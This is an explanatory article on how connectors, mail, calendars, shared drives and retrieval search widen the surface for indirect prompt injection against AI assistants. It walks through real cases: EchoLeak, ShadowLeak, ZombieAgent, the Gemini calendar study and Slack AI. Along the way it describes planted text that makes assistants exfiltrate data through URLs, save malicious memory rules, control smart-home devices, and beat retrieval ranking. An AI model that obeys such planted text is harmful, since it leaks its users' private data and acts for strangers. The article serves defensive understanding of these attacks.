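# How new connectors and retrieval sources widen the attack surface for indirect prompt injection

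## How an assistant comes to follow text in the data it reads

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an AI assistant will later read, and the assistant then acts for the attacker instead of its user. The attacker needs no account with the assistant and never talks to it directly. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that web pages, emails, documents and the output of other software can all carry these instructions.

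A chatbot with no outside links works from what its user types, while an assistant with access to a company's mail, shared files, wiki, chat channels and ticket queue also works from text written by customers, job applicants and strangers. Anyone who can fill in a support form can give the assistant text to read.

### Connectors, tools and the context window

A connector lets an assistant read from another service and often act in it. OpenAI calls its connectors apps. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, they let ChatGPT find a file in Google Drive, look up a Slack message or, in some services, create and update information. Microsoft's *Connectors overview* reports over 100 ready-made connectors for its Copilot assistant, including ones for Zendesk and Jira, which many companies use to handle tickets.

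Many connectors run on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to outside tools and data. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools, each of which is a single function, such as searching tickets or posting a reply. Each tool comes with a name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of its inputs. A tool call is the model's request to run a tool. The model normally chooses which tool to call. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), part of the current specification, describes tools as "model-controlled". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of public MCP repositories that found 177,436 tools from November 2024 to February 2026, with a growing share that take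 actions.

The context window is all the text the model takes as input when it produces its next output. Whatever a connector fetches has to enter the context window before the model can use it. Some connectors, which Microsoft calls synced, copy content from the outside service into an index ahead of time and search that index. Others, which Microsoft calls federated, query the service when the user asks. OpenAI Academy's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that ChatGPT searches an index when sync is on and makes a single live request when sync is off. The connector described in OpenAI's *Intercom* help page, which links ChatGPT to a customer-service platform, supports both methods.

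The choice between an index and a live query affects how long planted text lasts. An index keeps its copy of a ticket until the next sync picks up a change, so the assistant may still retrieve a malicious ticket after it is deleted at the source. A live query returns the source's current contents, including an edit the attacker made a minute earlier. Neither design filters by author. Microsoft's index stores an access list with each item, and its live connectors use the permissions of the person asking, according to Microsoft's *Federated connectors overview*. Both checks control who may read a ticket, and a support agent may read every ticket in the queue, whoever wrote it.

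### One request from start to finish

Suppose a support manager asks for a summary of the week's tickets. (OpenAI's Intercom page suggests a similar request for the past 24 hours.) Before the model processes the request, the application fetches a list of tools from each connected server and places the tools' names and descriptions in the context window next to the developer's instructions.

The model cannot access the ticket system directly. It produces a short piece of structured text containing a tool's name and arguments, in this case a ticket search and a date range. The application, which MCP calls the "host", passes the call to the server through a client, a component that connects to exactly one server. The server runs the search and returns the tickets as text. The host adds that text to the conversation and runs the model again.

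The context window now holds the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the manager's sentence and the text of, say, forty tickets by forty customers, all in one continuous stream. The model uses all of it to produce its next output, which may be the summary or another tool call. If one ticket contains planted text that requests a search of other customers' records, the model can respond by calling the tool to run that search. All the conventional software in the chain has worked correctly, including the ticket server, which ran a valid search under a valid account.

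The server that receives the second call gets little information about why it was made. The specification requires each request to carry the protocol version and the client software's name and capabilities. The example call in Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the July 2026 version, adds only a tool name ("search") and a query ("otters"). It doesn't record which words in the context window prompted the call.

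Isolating servers from one another does not solve this either. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that no server should be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server. This protects the servers from one another, but the host still holds the full conversation and combines what they all return, so a ticket from one server and a mail tool from another are in the same context window.

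A person might still notice and block the second call. The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but leaves the design of that check to each application. ChatGPT's settings range from asking every time to allowing all actions, an option limited to eligible apps or accounts. Some users can also set up tasks that start when a new Gmail message or Slack channel message arrives. The user may be away from the screen when a stranger's email starts such a task, and may not return to it unless an action needs approval.

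### Why labels do not make a boundary

Developers wrap each stretch of text in markers that give its role, such as system instructions, user input or tool output, and they train the model to treat user text as commands and tool output as information. But the model processes the markers and the text they enclose together, through the same attention mechanism, the part of the network through which pieces of text influence one another. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) traces the problem to the architecture's lack of a built-in distinction between instructions and passive data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) judges delimiters, role labels and written warnings to be useful practice but not "a hard security boundary".

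*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that four open models internally represented the role of a text according to how it sounded rather than how it was labelled. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role labels and trained simple classifiers to identify the role from a model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. The researchers then took user text from 200 real conversations and relabelled it as tool output. Across the four models, the classifiers still gave this text a 76 to 88% probability of being user text, and at most a 20% probability of being tool output.

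The same measurement predicted whether the agent would follow the planted text. In 1,000 simulated attacks, the agent did so 2% of the time when the model registered the text least strongly as the user's, and 70% of the time when it registered the text most strongly as the user's. Ye and colleagues probed models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

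*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) reports a compatible pattern in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Among the layers sampled, the distance between the model's internal representations of instruction text and user text was greatest at layer 8 and shrank from there to the final layer. This evidence is weaker because the two kinds of text came from separate collections and presumably differed in wording as well as role.

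*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless test of two current assistants, Claude and Codex, in November 2026. Each was given an algebra quiz and asked for complete worked answers. One version of the file contained an extra problem that software could extract but a human reader could not see. Both assistants recognised that something about the document was odd but solved the extra problem anyway. A filter that looks for malicious commands would have found nothing, because the document changed the assignment by adding what looked like more of the same work.

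### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. In SQL injection, someone types a fragment of SQL into a field on a web page, a carelessly written program pastes it into a query, and the database runs it. In both attacks, a system treats data as an instruction. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives an example of prompt injection in which a recruiting system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it.

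In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, David C, argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it suggests that they have similar cures. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command apart from the user's input, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command, whatever it contains. This works because a database engine already handles commands and values differently. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so a programmer has no separate channel for data. David C concludes that prompt injection may well never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has.

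That is a judgement about current models, and researchers are trying to build the missing separation between instructions and data. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* proposes wrapping both in typed, numbered blocks and training a model to carry out only those instructions that an explicit call names. The model learns this from examples, however, so at best it will usually keep the two apart, whereas a parameterised query guarantees it. Surapani and colleagues point out that a failure rate of a few percent is tolerable when the worst outcome is a poor answer, but not when the action is irreversible and the attacker can try again. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, was still calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem", as Poireault reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026).

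### The confused deputy

David C prefers the comparison with a "confused deputy", a program that someone with less authority gets to act on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at a computer time-sharing company. A compiler there had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records. The compiler had authority from two sources and could not indicate which one it was using for which file.

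An assistant with connectors is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. It holds the user's access to mail and tickets, and it reads text by people who have no such access. Surapani and colleagues point out that the user authorised it to read the ticket, not to follow instructions in it. Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it, so that a user's request can never draw on the compiler's own authority. David C objects that a language model remains "inherently confusable" because it cannot reliably tell whose request it is acting on. The damage then depends less on how clever the planted text is than on what the assistant has permission to do when it reads it.

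*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term "confused deputy" more narrowly, for attacks in which the assistant's own user lacks a permission that the assistant has. For example, an employee who can't open the personnel database might ask an assistant that can for everyone's salaries. In indirect prompt injection, the user may have every right to the data, but whoever planted the text does not.

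### From the first demonstrations to the lethal trifecta

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*, dropping the assumption in early work on prompt injection that the attacker was the person typing. They showed that text on a web page could redirect Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page, and they tested further attacks on applications they built with GPT-4. They compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code. Their list of delivery routes already included public web pages, email and text that users paste in. They also sketched an assistant that follows instructions in an email it reads to look up personal data and send email, at a time when few such assistants existed.

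Two years later that sketch described ordinary products. In June 2025 Willison reduced it to a combination of three capabilities, the "lethal trifecta":

1. Access to private data. The assistant can read information that the user or organisation wants to keep from outsiders.
2. Exposure to untrusted content. Text or images under an attacker's control can reach the model by any mechanism.
3. The ability to communicate externally, in a way that an attacker could use to steal the data.

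An attacker can use planted text to steal data from an assistant that meets all three of Willison's conditions, because one source of untrusted text, one source of sensitive data and one exit, meaning a route out to the attacker, together form an attack path. The conditions apply to the assistant and everything connected to it, and a single connector can meet more than one. A mailbox, for example, holds private data, and anyone can write to it. Willison's third condition is about data, but planted text can also do harm when nothing leaks, for instance by having the assistant delete a file or change a record. That requires only untrusted text and a tool that can act, so actions have to count as exits, as well as messages.

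Willison lists 17 reports of such attacks on products, including ChatGPT and Slack, between April 2023 and June 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could be sent out. These fixes left the model just as likely to follow planted text, and they work only where one company controls the whole product. A user who connects a mail server from one developer and a ticket server from another may be using a combination that neither developer has examined.

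## Email and calendar invitations

Anyone who knows a user's email address can put text into the mailbox that the user's assistant searches. Ordinary phishing works only if the user opens the message and then clicks or replies, but an assistant can retrieve planted text from a message the user has never opened. A calendar can be just as open to strangers, because some settings add their invitations to the user's events before the user responds.

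A mailbox contains both untrusted text and sensitive data, so an attacker needs only a way to send the data out. Between January and September 2025, researchers reported ways to do this in assistants from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found it, and the group's head, Ravia (2025), describes how it worked in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Copilot takes questions only from an organisation's own staff, but to answer them it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history, and the mailbox contains text from outsiders.

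The attack began with one email, which could come from any address. The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question about work and Copilot retrieved it alongside internal material. Copilot retrieved Aim Labs' test email for questions on various topics, so the attacker did not have to guess what the employee would ask.

The planted text directed the model to select sensitive information from the context window and put it in the web address of an image. When the employee's browser displayed Copilot's answer, it requested the image automatically, and the request sent the information to the attacker's server. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study, notes that the employee would have seen nothing more alarming than a broken link or image. Three Microsoft defenses failed to stop the attack: a filter for injected instructions, another that removed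 outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule that limited where images could come from.

The attacker could take anything in the context window, including the chat so far, the files Copilot had just fetched and details such as the user's name, but not the whole mailbox. The leaked data depended on what the employee had asked about, so a question about a planned acquisition would have exposed the acquisition papers.

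Ravia calls the central fault an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context window without the user's explicit consent. Ravia compares the email to a low-privilege program that uses the privileges of a more powerful one, which is another example of Hardy's confused deputy. The new term is meant to help people develop defences. Ravia points out that giving the stack overflow its own name, separate from other buffer overflows, was important in developing a defence against it. In EchoLeak, the warning sign was an outsider's email containing instructions about data outside the email.

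Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high), according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Both rated the attack as requiring no privileges and no action by the victim. Microsoft's score is higher because the company also counted effects beyond the vulnerable component and a small risk of altered data.

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation.

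Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft now strips some links and embedded images from incoming external content and has reportedly added options to exclude external messages from Copilot's answers in certain situations. Excluding these messages prevents outside attackers from reaching Copilot by email, but it also makes the assistant of little use to someone who spends the day answering customers' emails.

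Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first zero-click attack on a major AI application to cause concrete security damage, but Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In June 2026, *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) reported another Copilot flaw that leaked data. In December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three related methods, together named ReLeak.

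### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

In June 2025 the security company Radware found an attack on ChatGPT that sent data out directly from OpenAI's servers, rather than through the victim's browser as EchoLeak did. It targeted Deep Research, a mode that spends five to thirty minutes reading sources and then writes a report.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* demonstrates an attack on an agent that the user had connected to Gmail and allowed to browse the web. The mailbox held a genuine message containing an employee's name and address, and an email from the attacker with formatting that could hide the planted text from a human reader. When the user asked for deep research on the day's emails about a new employee, the agent read both messages and then opened a URL on the attacker's server that contained the employee's details. It did not ask for confirmation, and nothing appeared on the user's screen.

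The victim's employer could not have caught this by monitoring its own network or computers, because the request never passed through them. Radware also found no limit on which addresses the agent could open, whereas chat interfaces often load images only from a short list of sites. Radware reports that the final version of the attack worked every time in repeated tests, but does not say how many tests it ran. It demonstrated the attack only through Gmail, but argues that the attack would also work through any other connector that brings in text, including those for Outlook and Google Calendar.

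Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware and marked it as resolved on 3 September. After the fix, ChatGPT could open web addresses only exactly as supplied, so it could no longer add stolen data to them.

Radware reported a successor 23 days later, on 26 September. *ZombieAgent* describes how data could still leave without ChatGPT changing a web address. Again the attacker only had to send an email, and the attack began when the user asked ChatGPT to use Gmail. It put at risk the user's chat history and data in connected accounts such as Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub. Radware also showed that the attack could spread. Planted text made ChatGPT send email addresses from the victim's inbox to the attacker's server, which then emailed the same text to each one. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December.

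Ars Technica reported in *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* that, under the December fix, ChatGPT opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user supplied it in the chat. This is a better rule than the August one, which covered only one way of using an attacker's address and failed against another. The December rule depends on where the address came from, so it should hold against more variations of the attack.

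But both rules only restrict how data leaves, and a rule about links in emails doesn't stop data from leaving through a connector that can post a message or share a file. Ars Technica compares such fixes to responding to a compact car crash by putting up a highway guardrail that isn't designed for larger vehicles.

### How saved memory prolongs an attack

Text planted in an email normally affects only one conversation, because a new chat starts with an empty context window. If the assistant later retrieves the same email, the attack may start again. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) calls this "retrieval-dependent" persistence. A malicious calendar event can take effect whenever the user asks about upcoming events, but it is not guaranteed to.

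Saved memory makes the attack far more reliable. ChatGPT's memory feature, which is on by default, keeps information about the user between chats, and ChatGPT can add, edit and delete entries itself. In Radware's demonstration, the user shared a malicious file with ChatGPT once, and text planted in the file caused ChatGPT to save two rules to its memory. The first was to read a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions every time the user sent a message. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before it answered the user, even in new chats.

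OpenAI had tried to prevent this. According to SecurityWeek, ChatGPT normally cannot use memory in a chat that uses connectors. ChatGPT also could not open an attacker's web address stored in memory. Radware found a gap in the separation between memory and connectors. The attack is also harder to clean up because the rule is in memory and the instructions are in the mailbox. If a victim deletes the email but not the saved rule, another email can use that rule.

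An attacker can do harm by altering an assistant's memory, without stealing anything. After Radware altered a stored medical history, ChatGPT gave misleading and harmful medical advice. Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes seven ChatGPT vulnerabilities and techniques, including persistence and the theft of private information from memories. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that CoSnitch, an attack on Copilot that Microsoft has patched, tampered with saved memory.

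### The Gemini invitation study

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistant, mainly through the calendar. They tested the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. They assumed an attacker who is not an expert in attacking AI models and knows only the victim's email address.

In most of the tests, the planted text was in the title of a meeting invitation. It reached Gemini when the user asked a routine question about upcoming events. Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack because the user has to ask, but probably asks something similar several times a day. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak also required a question from the user, but the researchers who found them called them zero-click.

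Gemini has a central model that splits work among agents, such as one for the calendar and one for smart-home devices. To separate the agents, Google kept each one's context private and let only the central model start another agent. But every agent passes its output to the central model, and the calendar agent's output includes event titles. A title written by a stranger could therefore lead the smart-home agent to make a tool call.

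The 14 scenarios range from nuisance to serious intrusion. Planted text made Gemini read out abuse, promote an investment and delete a calendar event. It also made Gemini open the windows, switch on the boiler and control the lights in the researchers' home. On Android phones, Gemini could also launch other apps, which let the researchers stream video of the user through Zoom, estimate the user's location, start a file download and leak information to an outside server. The leaks were small, with the titles of six meetings exposed in one test and an email's subject line in another.

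Nassi and colleagues did not demonstrate all 14 scenarios. They argue that phishing and a self-spreading worm would be possible by the same means, and they cite an earlier demonstration of planting disinformation in Gemini's memory. The worm's critical rating, one of only four they give, therefore rests on argument rather than demonstration.

The ratings are based on a standard for assessing security risks in cars. The impact of an attack is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Its likelihood is the average of six scores, each from 0 to 3, for the equipment, skill, knowledge and preparation time that the attacker needs, how often the attack is possible, and how much the victim has to do.

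| Scenarios | Risk without new defences | Estimated risk with them |
|---|---|---|
| Opening windows, streaming video of the user, stealing emails, spreading a worm | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details, phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Abusive content, switching on the boiler, controlling lights, locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam, deleting events, downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
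| Disinformation through saved memory | Low | Very low |

Ten of the 14 scenarios rate high or above before the defences. That is 71%, although the paper gives 73%.

The lower ratings are estimates for a set of defences that Nassi and colleagues propose, such as stronger isolation between agents and a request for confirmation when an operation involves outside data. They do not come from retesting Gemini after Google's repairs. Nassi and colleagues reason that an attacker facing these defences would need deep AI expertise, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months of preparation.

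Those assumptions cut the likelihood score from 2.5 to 1.17, just inside the "unlikely" band, which ends at 1.2. If the attacker could prepare in under a month, the score would be 1.33, or "moderately likely", and all six scenarios now rated medium would rise to high. Radware reported a way round OpenAI's August fix for ChatGPT in less than two months, which is a reason to doubt the assumption about time, though ChatGPT is a different product with different defences.

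Nassi and colleagues disclosed their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. Before the findings became public, according to the statement they print, Google required confirmation for more sensitive actions, improved its detection of suspicious web addresses and deployed a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. Google also reran the original attacks internally, with many variations, and reported that its defences were robust, but the statement contains no success rates. It describes the attack techniques as "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on Google's live product.

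The security writer Bruce Schneier discussed the study in his response, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025). He shared David C's doubts about a complete fix and argued that one would first require new fundamental science of language models.

### Sender authentication and spam filtering

Email systems already use sender authentication to check whether a message really comes from the domain it claims to come from, which makes it harder for an outsider to pose as the finance department. It does not stop an attacker who writes from their own account. EchoLeak worked from any address, so even perfect authentication would not have blocked the email. Authentication is more useful when a company restricts its assistant's mail connector, for example by keeping external mail out of searches, because the company then has to know reliably which messages are external.

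Calendar settings offer a similar control. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only once the user has responded by email. Nassi and colleagues expect that most people keep the default. They also note that the attacker may be someone the victim knows, such as a spouse, a boss or a former friend. Even the strictest setting protects only the calendar, because the invitation email still arrives in the mailbox, where an assistant may find it.

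Spam filters look for signs such as dangerous attachments, deceptive links and mass mailing. Reddy and Gujral assume, without testing it, that a plain-text email with no malware would get past them. This is reasonable because business email is full of instructions to send, check or compile something, and a filter that blocked them all would block most legitimate work email. Ravia notes that the instructions in the EchoLeak email could easily pass for instructions to its human recipient.

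A person who opened such an email might find it dull or slightly confusing, and would probably do nothing. The same email is dangerous when the reader is an assistant with the company's files in its context window and a way to send data out. A filter that checks only the message has no information about either. Ravia considers such emails inherently difficult to detect, though not impossible, and adds that good collections of real injections for training a classifier are scarce.

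Text hidden from people is easier to deal with because software can remove invisible formatting and disguised characters before the assistant reads an email. Radware recommends this but expects it to help much less when a trusted agent can be manipulated into acting for the attacker. Planted text also doesn't have to be hidden. Radware has more confidence in continuously checking that the agent's actions match what the user asked for. It has a commercial interest because it is developing a product to protect AI agents.

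Criminals have begun to combine phishing with prompt injection. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Spam filters may catch these more easily than an email like EchoLeak's, because the part aimed at people can still contain the deceptive links and familiar tricks that the filters look for.

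## Shared documents, wikis and chat

A company's shared drive, wiki and chat history hold far more text than fits in a context window, so the assistant searches them for each question and reads only the few passages the search selects. An attacker's planted text can affect the model only if it is in one of those passages. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that most earlier tests of indirect prompt injection bypassed the search by putting the planted text where the model was certain to read it.

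### How a search selects text

The usual name for answering questions from retrieved text is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A typical system works in four steps:

1. Splitting. Software cuts each document into passages, because embedding models accept only a limited amount of text. One that Chang and colleagues tested takes 512 tokens, or a few hundred words.
2. Embedding. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The open models in the same study produce between 768 and 4,096 numbers per passage.
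3. Scoring. When a user asks a question, the system turns the question into a vector too and calculates how similar it is to the vector of each passage.
4. Selection. The system places the k passages with the highest scores in the context window, where k is a small number such as 5. Company systems also leave out passages that the user has no permission to read.

The most common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

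sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. To get q · d, the system multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

Suppose an embedding model produced only two numbers per passage and turned a question about claiming travel expenses into (3, 4). An expenses policy at (4, 3) would score (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 24/25, or 0.96, where each 5 is the length of one of the vectors.

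| Passage | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expenses policy | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| Guide to booking travel | (0, 1) | 0.80 |
| Planted text, first version | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| Planted text, reworded | (5, 12) | 0.97 |

If k is 2 and the collection holds the first version of the planted text, the assistant receives the policy and the booking guide but not the planted text. If the attacker rewords the planted text so that it appears to be about travel expenses, its score rises from 0.60 to 0.97. The planted text then ranks first, and the assistant no longer receives the booking guide.

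The formula has no term for a passage's author. A stranger's comment and the finance department's policy compete on the same terms.

### Whether a larger collection dilutes an attack

In this example, two more passages that each scored above 0.97 would push the planted text out, while a million passages about other subjects would change nothing because they would all score below 0.96. This suggests that a question is safer when the collection already holds many good answers to it, and that the total number of documents hardly matters.

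An early experiment showed that a collection's size gives little protection. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five malicious texts per question to a collection of 2,681,468 passages, and the model gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the questions. The simulated attacker knew the questions in advance but could not read the collection or query the retriever or the language model.

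Zou and colleagues set two conditions for each text. The search must select the text for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the model must then use it to produce the attacker's answer (the generation condition). Their texts contained false information, such as the wrong name for a company's chief executive, but no instructions. Zou and colleagues argued that injected instructions would be easier to detect and would often fail the retrieval condition, because prompt injection methods did nothing to help a text get retrieved.

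In January 2026, Chang and colleagues tested that second point using instructions instead of false facts. They used 11 standard collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, in fields such as finance, medicine and fact-checking. For each of 100 questions per collection, they planted one item and recorded whether it appeared in the top five results.

Planted text that had not been adapted to the question was never retrieved from any collection. Adding a short run of words, chosen by an automated search to bring the text's vector closer to the question's, got it retrieved almost every time in most collections. The two hardest collections needed a longer addition, which typically raised the rate above 80%. Finding these words cost less than a dollar per question and required access to the embedding model, but not to the collection.

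The size of the collection had no visible effect on these results, but competition from genuine documents did. Chang and colleagues measured this competition by the score of the fifth-best genuine document, which planted text has to beat. That score averaged about 0.64 in a medical collection where the attack never failed. In the largest collection, a set of web passages, it averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and reached 0.82 for those where the attack failed. A company's most exposed questions may therefore be the ones that its wiki barely covers.

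Larger and newer embedding models gave no protection, but attacks were less reliable when the attacker didn't know which model a company used. Text tuned to one small open model appeared in the results of an OpenAI model only 10% of the time, although text tuned to the OpenAI model carried over to most of the others. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports a similar contrast in 156,777 technical documents from a network security vendor. Attack documents written for general security collections never appeared in the results, but when the attacker used the vendor's embedding model, the planted documents ranked first or second in all three scenarios tested. Three scenarios are a very small sample, and an attacker could still guess the right model if a company uses a popular embedding service.

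For an attack to succeed, the assistant must also follow the planted instructions after retrieving them. Chang and colleagues planted single emails in a real archive from the energy company Enron and had an assistant built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answer ten questions about common topics in one user's mail. The search found the tuned emails almost every time. The assistant then sent a phishing link to all of the user's contacts in 92 to 98% of runs, depending on the version of the attack, but ran the attacker's program in only 2 to 4%. When they divided the work among several agents, the program ran and stole the user's login keys in up to 80% of runs. They suggest that the agent running the code treated it as coming from a trusted agent, because it never saw the email or the user's question.

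These experiments used only embedding search. Many real systems use hybrid search, which also matches exact words, and many add a reranker, a second model that reorders the results before the best few reach the assistant. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested neither and that both might weaken the attack.

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested reranking in a shopping search, where the attacker edits a product's description to get the product recommended. The paper compared seven attacks under two procedures. One placed the edited description directly among the search results, and the other made it compete for a place there. About a fifth of the edited descriptions that originally ranked tenth dropped out at the search stage. Fixed instructions to the model survived least often, at only 59%, because they diluted the words that had made the description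 relevant.

The reranker, by contrast, raised the attacks' success by an average of 16.5 percentage points when the search results were held fixed. It was itself a language model, so planted text could influence it. Passing only the top five results to the final model lowered the attacks' success by 4.6 points. Three of the seven attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time once they had to pass every stage, while the more effective attacks lost 13.8 points on average. Yin and colleagues conclude that tests which skip the search overstate the danger. Their conclusion applies to attackers who write for the model and ignore the search engine. Chang and colleagues' attackers wrote for both, and a reranker might not stop them, since it gives planted text another model to influence.

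### Assistants that search more than once

An assistant doing research may run many searches for one question. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes that every search is another opportunity to encounter planted text. If each search had an independent 5% chance of returning planted text, the chance that at least one of ten searches would return it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Successive searches return some of the same documents, so an agent's exposure grows more slowly than the number of searches. *ITER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,482 runs of a research agent that received ten results per search. On average, 7.6 results were new in the second search, 6.6 in the third, and only 3.9 per search from the eighth onward. Three searches therefore expose the agent to about 24 different documents instead of 10.

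Because of this overlap, 55% of the documents the agent opened appeared again in a later search, frequently in first place. Chen and colleagues treat these repeats as wasted space and trained a retriever that favours unread documents, which improved the agents' answers. They did not study security, but a retriever that finds more new documents will presumably also bring in text by more authors.

When an assistant searches repeatedly, it writes its own queries, which an attacker can't predict. Chang and colleagues found that agents often reworded the user's question before searching, sometimes heavily. In one task, this cut a simple attack method's success rate to 56%, but the tuned text still appeared in the search results every time.

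On the public web, an attacker may not need to predict the query. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, gave three open research agents 176 questions on 11 topics and found that different questions on a topic repeatedly led to the same few pages on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, where anyone can contribute. When they simulated changes to those pages, text added to one well-chosen page reached the agent in 57 to 76% of runs on a topic, even when it was as short as 13 words. The attacker in the study aimed to promote a product or a false claim, not to steal data. A company wiki could have the same weakness if dozens of people can edit a page that many questions lead to, such as one on setting up a new laptop.

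*Architecture Matters* (2026) compares systems that search once with systems that search repeatedly. It finds repeated searching the most practical choice for handling honest mistakes, such as outdated pages and conflicting policies, because the assistant in effect takes a majority vote. But repeated searching made things worse when the text was written to deceive. In 63% of its wrong answers, the system that searched repeatedly echoed the attacker's claims that other information was out of date, compared with 34% for the system that searched once.

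### Slack AI

In August 2024 the security company PromptArmor showed that one member of a Slack workspace could steal data from another member's private channels. Slack is a workplace chat service, and its assistant, Slack AI, answers questions by searching messages. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attacker who creates a public channel, remains its only member and plants text there. Other members would see the channel only if they searched for it, but Slack AI searches every public channel, including those the user has not joined.

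In the demonstration, the victim had stored an API key, a password that programs use, in a private channel. When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, the search returned both the victim's message and the attacker's. Slack AI then displayed what looked like an error message, with a link that contained the key. The key reached the attacker's server only if the victim clicked the link, whereas EchoLeak needed no click.

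The attacker's message had shaped Slack AI's answer, but the answer cited only the private channel. The message was also missing from the first page of ordinary search results, so a suspicious user would have had trouble tracing the link to it. In a second demonstration, which produced a plain phishing link, Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were somewhat random, which makes them unreliable for investigating an attack.

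PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August. Slack replied five days later that the evidence was insufficient because every member of a workspace can search its public channels, which it called "intended behavior". Slack was right about who can read public messages, but PromptArmor's complaint was that one member's message could control what Slack AI did with another member's private data.

Slack (2024) deployed a patch on 20 August, the day PromptArmor publicly disclosed the problem. Slack said that someone with an existing account could phish users for certain data under "very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

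The need for an account limited the attack, but on the day of PromptArmor's report, Slack AI began to search uploaded files and connected drives as well as messages. PromptArmor had already finished its tests, but considered it highly likely that the attack would also work through a PDF that an employee downloaded from the internet and uploaded to Slack. In that case the attacker would not need to be in the workspace. Administrators could turn file search off.

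### AgentFlayer

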